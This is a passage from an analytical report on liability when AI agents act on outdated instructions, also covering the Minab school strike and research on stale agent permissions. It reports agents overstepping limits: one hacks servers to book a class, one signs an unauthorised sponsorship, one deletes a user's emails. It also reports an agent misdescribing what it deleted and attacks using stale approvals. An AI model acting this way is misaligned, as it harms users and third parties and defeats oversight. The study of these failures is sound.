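Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, focuses more on how to divide responsibility among several parties than on whether anyone owed a duty. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which a plan not only predicts what a person will do but also rules out alternatives and guides later decisions. A plan must therefore be stable enough to guide those decisions, yet open to revision when new information arrives. A payment agent easily keeps to a plan. A person who planned on Monday to pay the old account would drop that plan on reading Wednesday's email, but the agent may still make the payment.

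Yao uses the theory to identify what a court should look for: who controlled the method, what the user authorised, who relied on whom, and where the agent departed from its task. Most of these factors are familiar from older law. Yao does not think that AI agents share plans with people as colleagues do.

A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
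2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects a third party, without asking for confirmation?

Yao compares an agent that pursues the user's goal by an unauthorised method to an independent contractor, such as a builder hired to put on a new roof. The customer is not usually liable for how the builder does the work. Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with another one to an employee who abandons work for a personal errand, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. If a person controls every step, the agent is only a tool and ordinary product law applies. If a professional follows an AI system's advice, the court asks whether the system showed its sources and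 uncertainty clearly enough for the professional to check them.

Yao's example of an unauthorised method comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the expense, so Yao would look first at whether the developer or deployer had provided spending limits and a chance to confirm the deal. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts, he would bear some of the blame.

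The answers are different for the invoice. The owner set the goal, the payment served it, and the agent had permission to pay that account. Unlike Heyneman, the owner had approved the method, so Yao's contractor comparison would protect the owner less. But a payment is hard to reverse, so the answer to the fourth question may still count against the firm if its agent didn't ask for confirmation. And if the owner relied on the firm's advertising that its agent watched for changes in suppliers' details, the owner had a reasonable excuse for not watching for them.

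Yao's proposed standard of care for developers covers an issue that the four questions leave out, which is whether a permission was still sound when the agent used it. Under this standard, a long-running agent should check periodically that its work still matches what the user wants, because one permission screen at the start does little once the agent has been acting for days. The invoice agent made no such check, so the firm would probably have fallen short. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a firm that kept poor logs, which is sensible because the firm often controls the only evidence of what the agent read. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against court decisions.

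### Whether agency law transfers

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies the law of principals and human agents more directly to AI agents. A principal can be liable for *negligent selection*, by choosing an unsuitable agent, or for *negligent supervision*, by failing to monitor one. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the task. An agent that designs a public library, selects the materials and orders them needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

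A principal may also be *vicariously* liable, meaning liable for the agent's wrong without having been careless. Gabison and Xian assume that the user has enough control for this, as an employer does. Yao assumes that a user who sets only the goal does not. Under Gabison and Xian's assumption, the user might be liable even after choosing and supervising the agent with care. Under Yao's, the user usually would not be. Neither comparison is exact. An AI agent cannot be sued as a careless contractor can, so Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place. But ordinary law does not make a toolmaker liable for every bad decision a contractor makes with its tools, so a court would still need to find something wrong with the product before holding the developer liable.

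Other scholars doubt that agency law applies at all. Desai (2026) quotes the Restatement, which defines agency as a consensual relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent, and Gabison and Xian concede that current AI agents cannot form a true agency relationship.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent takes direction from too many parties. The company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer that built the agent and the user all shape what it does, and the user cannot see most of the others' instructions. The threat of liability makes human agents careful because they can lose money, reputation or freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. The tests for when an employer must pay for an employee's actions do not fit AI agents either,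 because courts often ask whether the employee acted from personal motives.

An earlier version of that paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, suggested treating everything an AI agent does as within the scope of its employment, which would make the provider fully responsible. This rule would be simple and compensate victims, but it goes too far in the invoice example, because the provider would pay even if the owner had read the supplier's warning and left the agent running. The later version recommends dividing duties among the companies involved, with strict liability for defined kinds of harm and help for victims who cannot get the evidence.

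Kolt (2026) takes a middle position that seems the most practical. Agency law helps identify problems with AI agents, including how much they may decide and whose interests they serve. But its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that decides very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret. Courts could still use agency law to interpret an instruction by asking what a reasonable agent would have understood at the time, without treating software as if it owed anyone loyalty.

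The principal keeps much of the risk whichever side wins. Without calling software a legal agent, a court can still find that the owner was careless in choosing a product that never checks for changes, or in leaving it unsupervised. The supplier does not need to prove carelessness, because the business still owes the debt. The owner cannot recover anything from the agent, so any claim must be against the software's provider, whose terms of service may exclude it.

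### An agent that can read the warning

Suppose the owner gave the agent access to the accounts inbox, and its log shows that it opened the supplier's email on Wednesday. If a human bookkeeper had opened the email, agency law would generally treat the business as knowing the email's contents. There is a good argument for the same result when an AI agent opens it, because otherwise a business could reduce what it legally knows by replacing its bookkeeper with software.

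According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court that accepted this argument could treat knowledge the same way. But a corporation's knowledge normally comes from its employees, so attributing an AI agent's knowledge to a business would be a new step.

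It is also hard to establish whether the agent understood the email. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed the names from a stored file, but the text of the current session still contained them. Cheong and colleagues also report that a model's written reasoning is not a faithful record of how it reached an answer. A log might therefore show that the agent "considered" the warning when the warning had no effect on the payment, or omit the warning when it did have an effect.

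Fraudsters would also try to exploit such a rule. AI agents have trouble telling their owner's instructions from other text they read, and a false warning about stolen bank details is easy to write. The better rule is that such an email gives the business notice of a possible problem, without requiring the business to treat it as true. The agent would then have to hold the payment and ask a person, as a careful bookkeeper would.

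A court could apply this rule without deciding what the agent understood. It would ask whether the business had given the agent the job of handling payment messages, and whether the warning arrived in time for a reasonably designed system to act. This resembles the commercial rule on notice, which depends on whether a business had reasonable routines. An owner could not avoid the rule by cutting the agent off from the inbox, because that might itself be careless, just as it was careless to send tugs to sea without a working radio.

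### Products that change after sale

Product law usually concerns an earlier moment than negligence does. Under the European Union's 1985 directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This rule suits AI agents badly because a developer may keep altering an agent for years, whereas a product like a kettle changes little after it leaves the factory.

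Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's earlier product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it covers software and AI and includes presumptions that make defects easier to prove.

If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, the court considers the product's safety up to the time that control ends. Being able to supply software updates counts as control. The manufacturer also cannot rely on the product's original condition if the defect came from an update it controlled or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers may never give up control, so a court can judge the agent as it was when it acted.

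Abungu imagines an agent that turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Suppose the agent was safe when the resident bought it in January 2027, but in March the stove's maker changed the command for "off". By June the developer still had not updated the agent, and it left the stove burning. The developer could not escape liability just because the agent had worked in January. It might escape liability if it had sent an update that the resident refused to install, because the installation was outside the developer's control.

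Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that time also includes the period in which they control the product. The hospital in *Roe* could rely on what doctors knew in 1947. Under this directive, a developer that still controlled its product in 1951 would have to take account of what the textbooks said by then.

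The directive does not help the business owner. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. A misdirected payment is none of these. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so an outdated account number is not a defect in itself. An agent that never refreshes its records might be defective, but a claim would still require someone to have suffered a covered kind of harm.

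Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported the same month that many countries were making no progress and that national differences were already appearing. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

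### Fault and strict liability in Singapore

Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, so IMDA's working group considered what might fill the gap. It used the example of Alice, who tells a personal assistant agent to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. It hacks the cloud company's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other people's data.

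Under a fault-based system, the victims would have difficulty at every stage. The group doubted that the agent's provider had a close enough relationship with them to owe a duty. The group proposed to judge Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", but it was unclear how much supervision to expect from her. Having to watch the agent all night would defeat its purpose. Hacking might also be too remote from booking a class for anyone to have foreseen it. The group recognised that the victims could have lost money even if everybody had taken reasonable care.

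Strict liability would compensate victims without requiring them to find out who was at fault. The developer, provider and deployer might share the liability, or one might pay first and recover contributions from the others. Some members thought this would encourage better safeguards. Others worried that firms would face unlimited claims, and that users would become careless if somebody else always paid.

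That second worry is serious for the invoice, since the owner was probably in the best position to have the email read. The case for strict liability is stronger for the gas valve, where the harm may be fatal and the repair crew has no influence over the software. The group discussed compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or capping the amount, but recommended no particular policy. It also pointed out that businesses can settle some of these questions by contract. For example, a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within that week, so a person has time to catch an outdated order.

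### The British statement, court rulings and bills

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, is more confident about existing law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version says more than the draft did about *non-delegable duties*, which a person cannot discharge by handing the work to somebody else. A business that owes such a duty remains responsible however carefully it chose its AI agent. 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* notes that the statement also discusses negligence for *not* using AI. A business that ignores a cheap tool for spotting changed bank details may one day be held liable, like the tug owner without radios. The statement is guidance and does not bind the courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points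 out.

Courts have so far given little support to the idea that software is responsible for itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, even though another page of its website gave the correct rule.

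In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it to screen candidates. This theory treats the company as the agent, so it avoids the problem that software cannot consent to be one. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, to the extent that they concerned the design of its chatbot app. Both were early rulings on whether a claim could proceed, and neither case involved an AI agent that carried out an instruction after conditions had changed.

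Legislators have also begun to restrict the defence that an AI system acted on its own. Yao reports that California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy alone as a defence. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The word "unintended" is hard to apply to outdated instructions. In Singapore's example, the hack was plainly unintended, but the owner did intend the agent to pay the old account. Whether the draft would cover that payment may depend on whether a court considers what the owner wanted when giving the instruction or what the owner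 would have wanted when the agent paid.

### How people divide the blame

Jurors might blame an AI agent's provider too little when the agent's owner also made a mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. An owner who ignores a warning and an agent that fails to look for it have arguably both made errors, so jurors might judge them similarly. But the participants were judging mistakes made within moments of each other, and might judge mistakes made several days apart differently.

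Delegating to AI can also make people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they set an AI system's goal by choosing how far it should favour profit over accuracy. This let them cheat without telling the system to lie. A court that looked only at the wording of an instruction would miss this, and would reward owners for keeping their instructions vague.

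### When a crime would require recklessness

Carelessness with an AI agent will rarely be a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, manslaughter and endangering another person require recklessness, and negligent homicide requires a death and gross carelessness.

How specifically the risk is described also matters for recklessness. Nearly everyone who uses an AI agent knows that it may act on outdated facts, and that general knowledge should not be enough to make them reckless. A manager who has already seen the agent reopen a gas valve on an old schedule, and who leaves it running while crews are at work, knows of a much more specific danger. That manager could be reckless even without having read the notice about Thursday's repair.

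## The Minab school strike of 2026 and outdated target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, but American target data still listed it as part of the naval base next door. As with the misdirected invoice payment, someone had acted on a record that was once correct but had become outdated.

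People put the building on a target list and approved the attack, and officers chose the coordinates for the Tomahawk cruise missiles, which were not autonomous weapons. The many human decisions behind the strike stretch over a decade and several organisations, and perhaps nobody who decided to attack the building knew it was a school. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the inside detail comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists.

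### From naval base to school

In 2013 the building stood inside a navy compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which was a lawful target. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the building and the compound in 2016, as Kumar reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that in those years watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the school got a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

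An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises these details from Los Angeles Times reporting. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

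A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The official said one analyst identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information did not spread far enough between agencies to reach the people developing targets.

Newer pictures were available. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows people standing in front of the walled-off school. The image also shows new gates and probable guard posts in the base, so anyone planning to attack the base had a military reason to look at a recent picture. According to the New York Times, the images behind the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall. Old pictures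 would then be only part of the explanation, because somebody would also have failed to compare the picture with the label.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press, news that bombs were falling on Tehran arrived at about 9.40 a.m., and staff at the school began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

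The attackers evidently aimed at the building. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) reports that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. That does not mean the attackers knew what was inside.

Estimates of the dead range from 156 to about 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media settled on 168, which Amnesty International also used. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a figure of 175, which it attributed to Iranian state media. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified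 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. That estimate is probably the most reliable because it is based on named victims, though outside researchers could not visit the site.

### What the Maven system did

The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence and planning tools and can condense hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder adds that Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

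None of this shows that Maven or Claude picked the school. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive in choosing targets. The false description was also much older than the software.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that account, in which officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated records, while Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

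These accounts are compatible. Even if Maven did not help create the error, it could have made people less likely to find it, because staff who think a program checks the age of a record have less reason to check it themselves. If Maven was not designed to catch old entries, the staff in Bloomberg's account were relying on a check that nobody made, unlike the nurse in *Roe*, who could rely on an anaesthetist who inspected every ampoule. Just Security warns that software of this kind may give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

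### Whether it was reasonable to trust the database

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that article 57's duty to verify targets is customary international law, so its officers had to do whatever checking was feasible.

The officers who relied on the database have a case. It was the military's authoritative record, and nobody can investigate every entry from scratch. Semafor points out that reviewers with only old information, and no current picture to compare it with, would have had little reason to doubt that the whole site was military. The officers were also preparing a very large operation. CNN's sources said analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

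The case against them is stronger. The school was a fixed building that had been there for years, and the attackers chose when to start the war rather than reacting to a sudden threat. If comparing two satellite images took an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. If that was too much work, commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list. The same objection applied to the German bombing of Wieluń in 1939.

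An analyst recognised the school in 2019, without knowing that anyone would attack it, so the US military already had the information and skills to avoid the mistake. Like the other tows' decision to shelter in *The T.J. Hooper*, this evidence comes from before the harm, so hindsight could not have affected it. After the strike, the school might look more obvious than it was, because people who know that children died there will notice a painted sports field that a tired analyst looking through hundreds of images might miss.

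The military as a whole therefore probably failed to take feasible precautions. Individual fault is harder to assign because the people involved knew different things.

### The intelligence agency

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the description of the building. Its failure to notice a new wall in one Iranian town in 2016 is hard to call a breach of the law of war, because the duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. As far as is publicly known, nobody was planning this attack in 2016.

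The agency's position was worse after 2019 because one of the government's own analysts had the right answer. That analyst seems to have done the job properly. The failure was that the tool was not linked to the database, and perhaps also that reviewers left the entry unchanged. If applied here, the commercial rule on notice would place responsibility on the managers who knew about the gap and had years to close it. The law of war has no equally clear rule about what an organisation knows.

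### The targeting staff and the commander

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, turned the DIA's description into coordinates. Just Security places the main failure at this stage, which American doctrine calls target development. The doctrine requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers may not accept a database entry unchecked. A military lawyer also reviews proposed targets, but would have no reason to object if shown only the old description.

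These officers could have prevented the strike by looking at one recent image before they acted. But if their superiors gave them a few minutes per target and told them that somebody else had checked the data, most of the blame belongs to those superiors.

The commander who approved the target probably never saw the raw images, and could normally rely on competent staff. But commanders can ask for *target vetting*, an optional extra check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. A commander who skipped it would be much easier to blame than one who ordered it and received a wrong answer.

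Decisions by senior officials may also have contributed to the strike. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who used to work at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts stopped the work of updating it. If so, the cuts removed a safeguard that might have caught the DIA's mistake. But nobody has shown publicly that an updated list would have included this school by 28 February.

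### The vendor

Palantir did not choose the target or decide to attack it. The armed forces have the duty to verify targets, and they cannot transfer that duty to a supplier by buying its software.

Whether Palantir owed the Pentagon anything depends on what it had said Maven would do. If its contract or training materials had promised that Maven would flag old records, and the program did not, the Pentagon could reasonably complain. If Palantir had clearly warned that Maven did not check whether records were accurate, the officers who expected it to would be at fault. Bloomberg's account leaves both possibilities open. The victims' families would have a much harder time suing, because immunities protect armed forces and their contractors.

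### The missiles after the first

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three strikes in quick succession, Crust News reports two, and the Associated Press could not verify the number.

The number of strikes matters because the law requires attackers to stop when it becomes apparent that a target is civilian. According to Just Security, the principal moved the surviving children to a prayer room after the first strike and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether targeting officers knew the result of the first strike before they released the other missiles, or had programmed all the strikes in advance with no chance to reconsider.

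The school's calls to parents do not show when the US military knew it had hit a school. The Associated Press and Airwars found that the school was already phoning parents before any missile hit it. Even if the calls continued after the first strike, they show only what families in Minab knew, and American officers would have needed their own way to find out. A US official said the military knew it had struck targets nearby but took time to confirm that a school was among them.

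If the missiles arrived within a minute or two, no human could realistically have assessed the first hit before the second. We would then need to examine the earlier decision to fire several missiles without a pause. That may be a normal way to destroy a military building, and it would be unreasonable mainly because nobody had checked what the building was. But an officer who saw children in the ruins and then fired another missile would have known the target was civilian, regardless of how the database classified it. No published evidence shows that this happened.

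### Breach, recklessness and war crimes

Just Security concludes that failing to check current intelligence before hitting a fixed building breached the duty to take precautions. It finds a war crime unlikely on the known facts, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and no one in the targeting chain appears to have known the building was a school.

Just Security also doubts that command responsibility applies, but part of its reasoning is mistaken because it uses article 28's more lenient test for civilian superiors to assess military commanders. Its conclusion is probably still right, because officers who honestly believed an old record probably committed no crime for which their commander could be responsible.

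Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, takes a broader view of the mental element, arguing in Lawfare that recklessness can be enough. Kumar relies on *Galić*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, and the jurist Antonio Cassese, who gave the example of someone who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. In April, more than 100 US-based experts similarly stated that the strike likely broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Kumar admits that scholars disagree and that the US military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately.

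In a March statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime, and asked for full reparation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. The demand for reparation does not depend on proving anyone guilty.

The UN mission went furthest, finding in September reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that the failure to verify went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). According to a Reuters article carried by Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also reported that they had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it sufficiently.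 Most other accounts do not mention this commander. If the claim is correct, the attackers had recent intelligence about the site as well as the old record, which gave them even more reason to look at the building again.

The mission found that "the US" was reckless, which is a reasonable way to discuss a state's responsibility but would not be enough to convict a person. The analyst knew about the school but, as far as is known, not about the attack, and the officers who knew about the attack were apparently unaware of the school. Senior officials may have known that target records were often years old without having this building in mind. A prosecutor cannot combine what these people knew and attribute it all to one defendant.

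The strongest case for recklessness would be against someone senior who knew that the records were unreliable and that many targets were in towns, but approved the strikes without a fresh check. Like the manager who schedules a gas valve without checking for crews, that person could hardly use not knowing about this particular school as a defense. Bryant's claim that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date makes such a case possible, but it does not show what the approving commander knew.

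### Dereliction of duty

Just Security regards dereliction of duty as a more realistic charge. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, makes it an offence to fail in a duty that the accused knew or should have known about. The failure can be negligent, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the officer knew about the school or meant to harm anyone.

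This charge suits cases of outdated information better than most, because the court would focus on when someone should have checked. An officer assigned to confirm the building's use before it went on the target list would have failed in that duty even if the attack had never happened.

A prosecutor using Article 92 would still have to connect the missed check to a particular person. It would be hard to convict someone for skipping target vetting if vetting was optional, so the general requirement to use current data is a better basis for a charge. Article 92 also covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst, a Palantir employee or the defense secretary. A conviction for neglecting one's duty might also seem a poor description of what happened to more than 100 children. Kumar notes the wider problem that the code contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors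 must use ordinary offences such as murder, which fit badly with decisions about targets.

### Belgrade, and the report on Minab

Nobody faced a criminal trial for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA, which had proposed the target, instead disciplined the employees who had handled the information, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six others.

The two errors differ slightly. In Belgrade the planners had the wrong location for their target, while in Minab they had the location they wanted but an outdated description of what was there. In both cases the lists of protected buildings were also out of date. The mistake at Minab is harder to excuse because the US military had known since Belgrade, 27 years earlier, that this could happen.

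Kumar finds that American inquiries from Belgrade onwards have focused on the rules of engagement without investigating possible war crimes, and that the Pentagon has disciplined people in only a few cases. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules, but said the attack was not a war crime because hitting a hospital was unintentional.

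The official position on Minab has shifted. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. In June, Trump said that "Nobody did that on purpose", but around the same time he also told reporters, "I don't think it was us." The White House and State Department rejected the UN findings in September, mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council that had commissioned them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither published a competing account of who checked the target.

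The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. A general from outside the chain of command led the Minab inquiry, and Bloomberg reported in October that the inquiry's report had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. No published version was known in early December. The report might show whether anyone asked for target vetting and whether the later missiles could have been stopped. Without those facts, it is hard to judge any individual officer.

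## Ways to keep delegated authority current

At Minab, an old description of a building stayed in use because nobody compared it with a recent picture before the strike. AI agents can also act on permissions that have outlasted the reasons for giving them. Engineers have proposed many remedies. Most either make a permission expire or check it again before the agent uses it.

### Permissions that outlive their reason

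Coding agents usually ask before running a command that could do damage, and some let the user approve similar commands in advance. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examined how eight production coding agents store these approvals. Four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) kept reusable rules that let later actions go ahead without a new request. OpenCode's rule covered only the exact command approved, and only within the same project, while Goose's covered every use of the same tool. A permission given for one job could therefore still apply in a later session, to a job the user had never considered.

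In tests on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, old approvals that were still in force also raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all of which the makers have since fixed. In five of them, something changed after the user gave approval, such as the contents of an approved script, and the approval still worked. Only these five are cases of stale permission. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the user had not approved, which can happen even when the permission is only minutes old.

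### Whether agents notice a change

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models carried out tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. Their instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent went ahead without authority.

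| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's filter blocked the rest. The figures without a signal overstate how often the agents were at fault, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to learn of the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT used it to check after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12.

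*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) also found that models often fail to check for changes that a request does not mention. The researchers gave eight frontier models web search and asked about recent deaths both directly and indirectly. One direct question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. An indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who might write a new foreword for a book. Models working at high effort almost always discovered a death when asked directly, but their accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points when the request did not mention the person. For politicians and officials who had left their posts, it fell by 15 points. Where the researchers could inspect the searches, most of the failures over deaths happened because the model never checked whether the person was alive.

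This suggests that an agent handling the invoice would probably find the supplier's warning if the owner asked whether the bank details had changed, but may never look for it if the owner only told it to pay.

An agent that finds the new information may still not use it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes answer with an old value even though the update is in the same conversation. In open-source models, the researchers could recover the new value from the model's internal state, so the model had the information but failed to select it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes something in an agent's memory outdated. The best model scored 55.2%.

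### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her much larger real inbox triggered *compaction*, which condenses a long session to fit the amount of text a model can handle. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

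Accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of a command to bin all emails older than 15 February except those on a list of messages to keep, which suggests that the agent was not trying to empty the inbox. Yue herself provided the explanation for the failure.

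Yue still wanted the agent to follow her instruction to wait, so the instruction was not stale. The agent had lost that limit but kept pursuing its goal. A limit that exists only in the agent's conversation can disappear this way, so the mail system should enforce it by blocking any deletion that lacks a fresh confirmation. A stop command should also go to the mail system, since an agent that has lost one instruction may ignore the next.

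### Expiry dates and single-use permissions

For the supplier's invoice, too, the mechanisms below work best if the payment system enforces them, regardless of what the agent has read or stored in memory.

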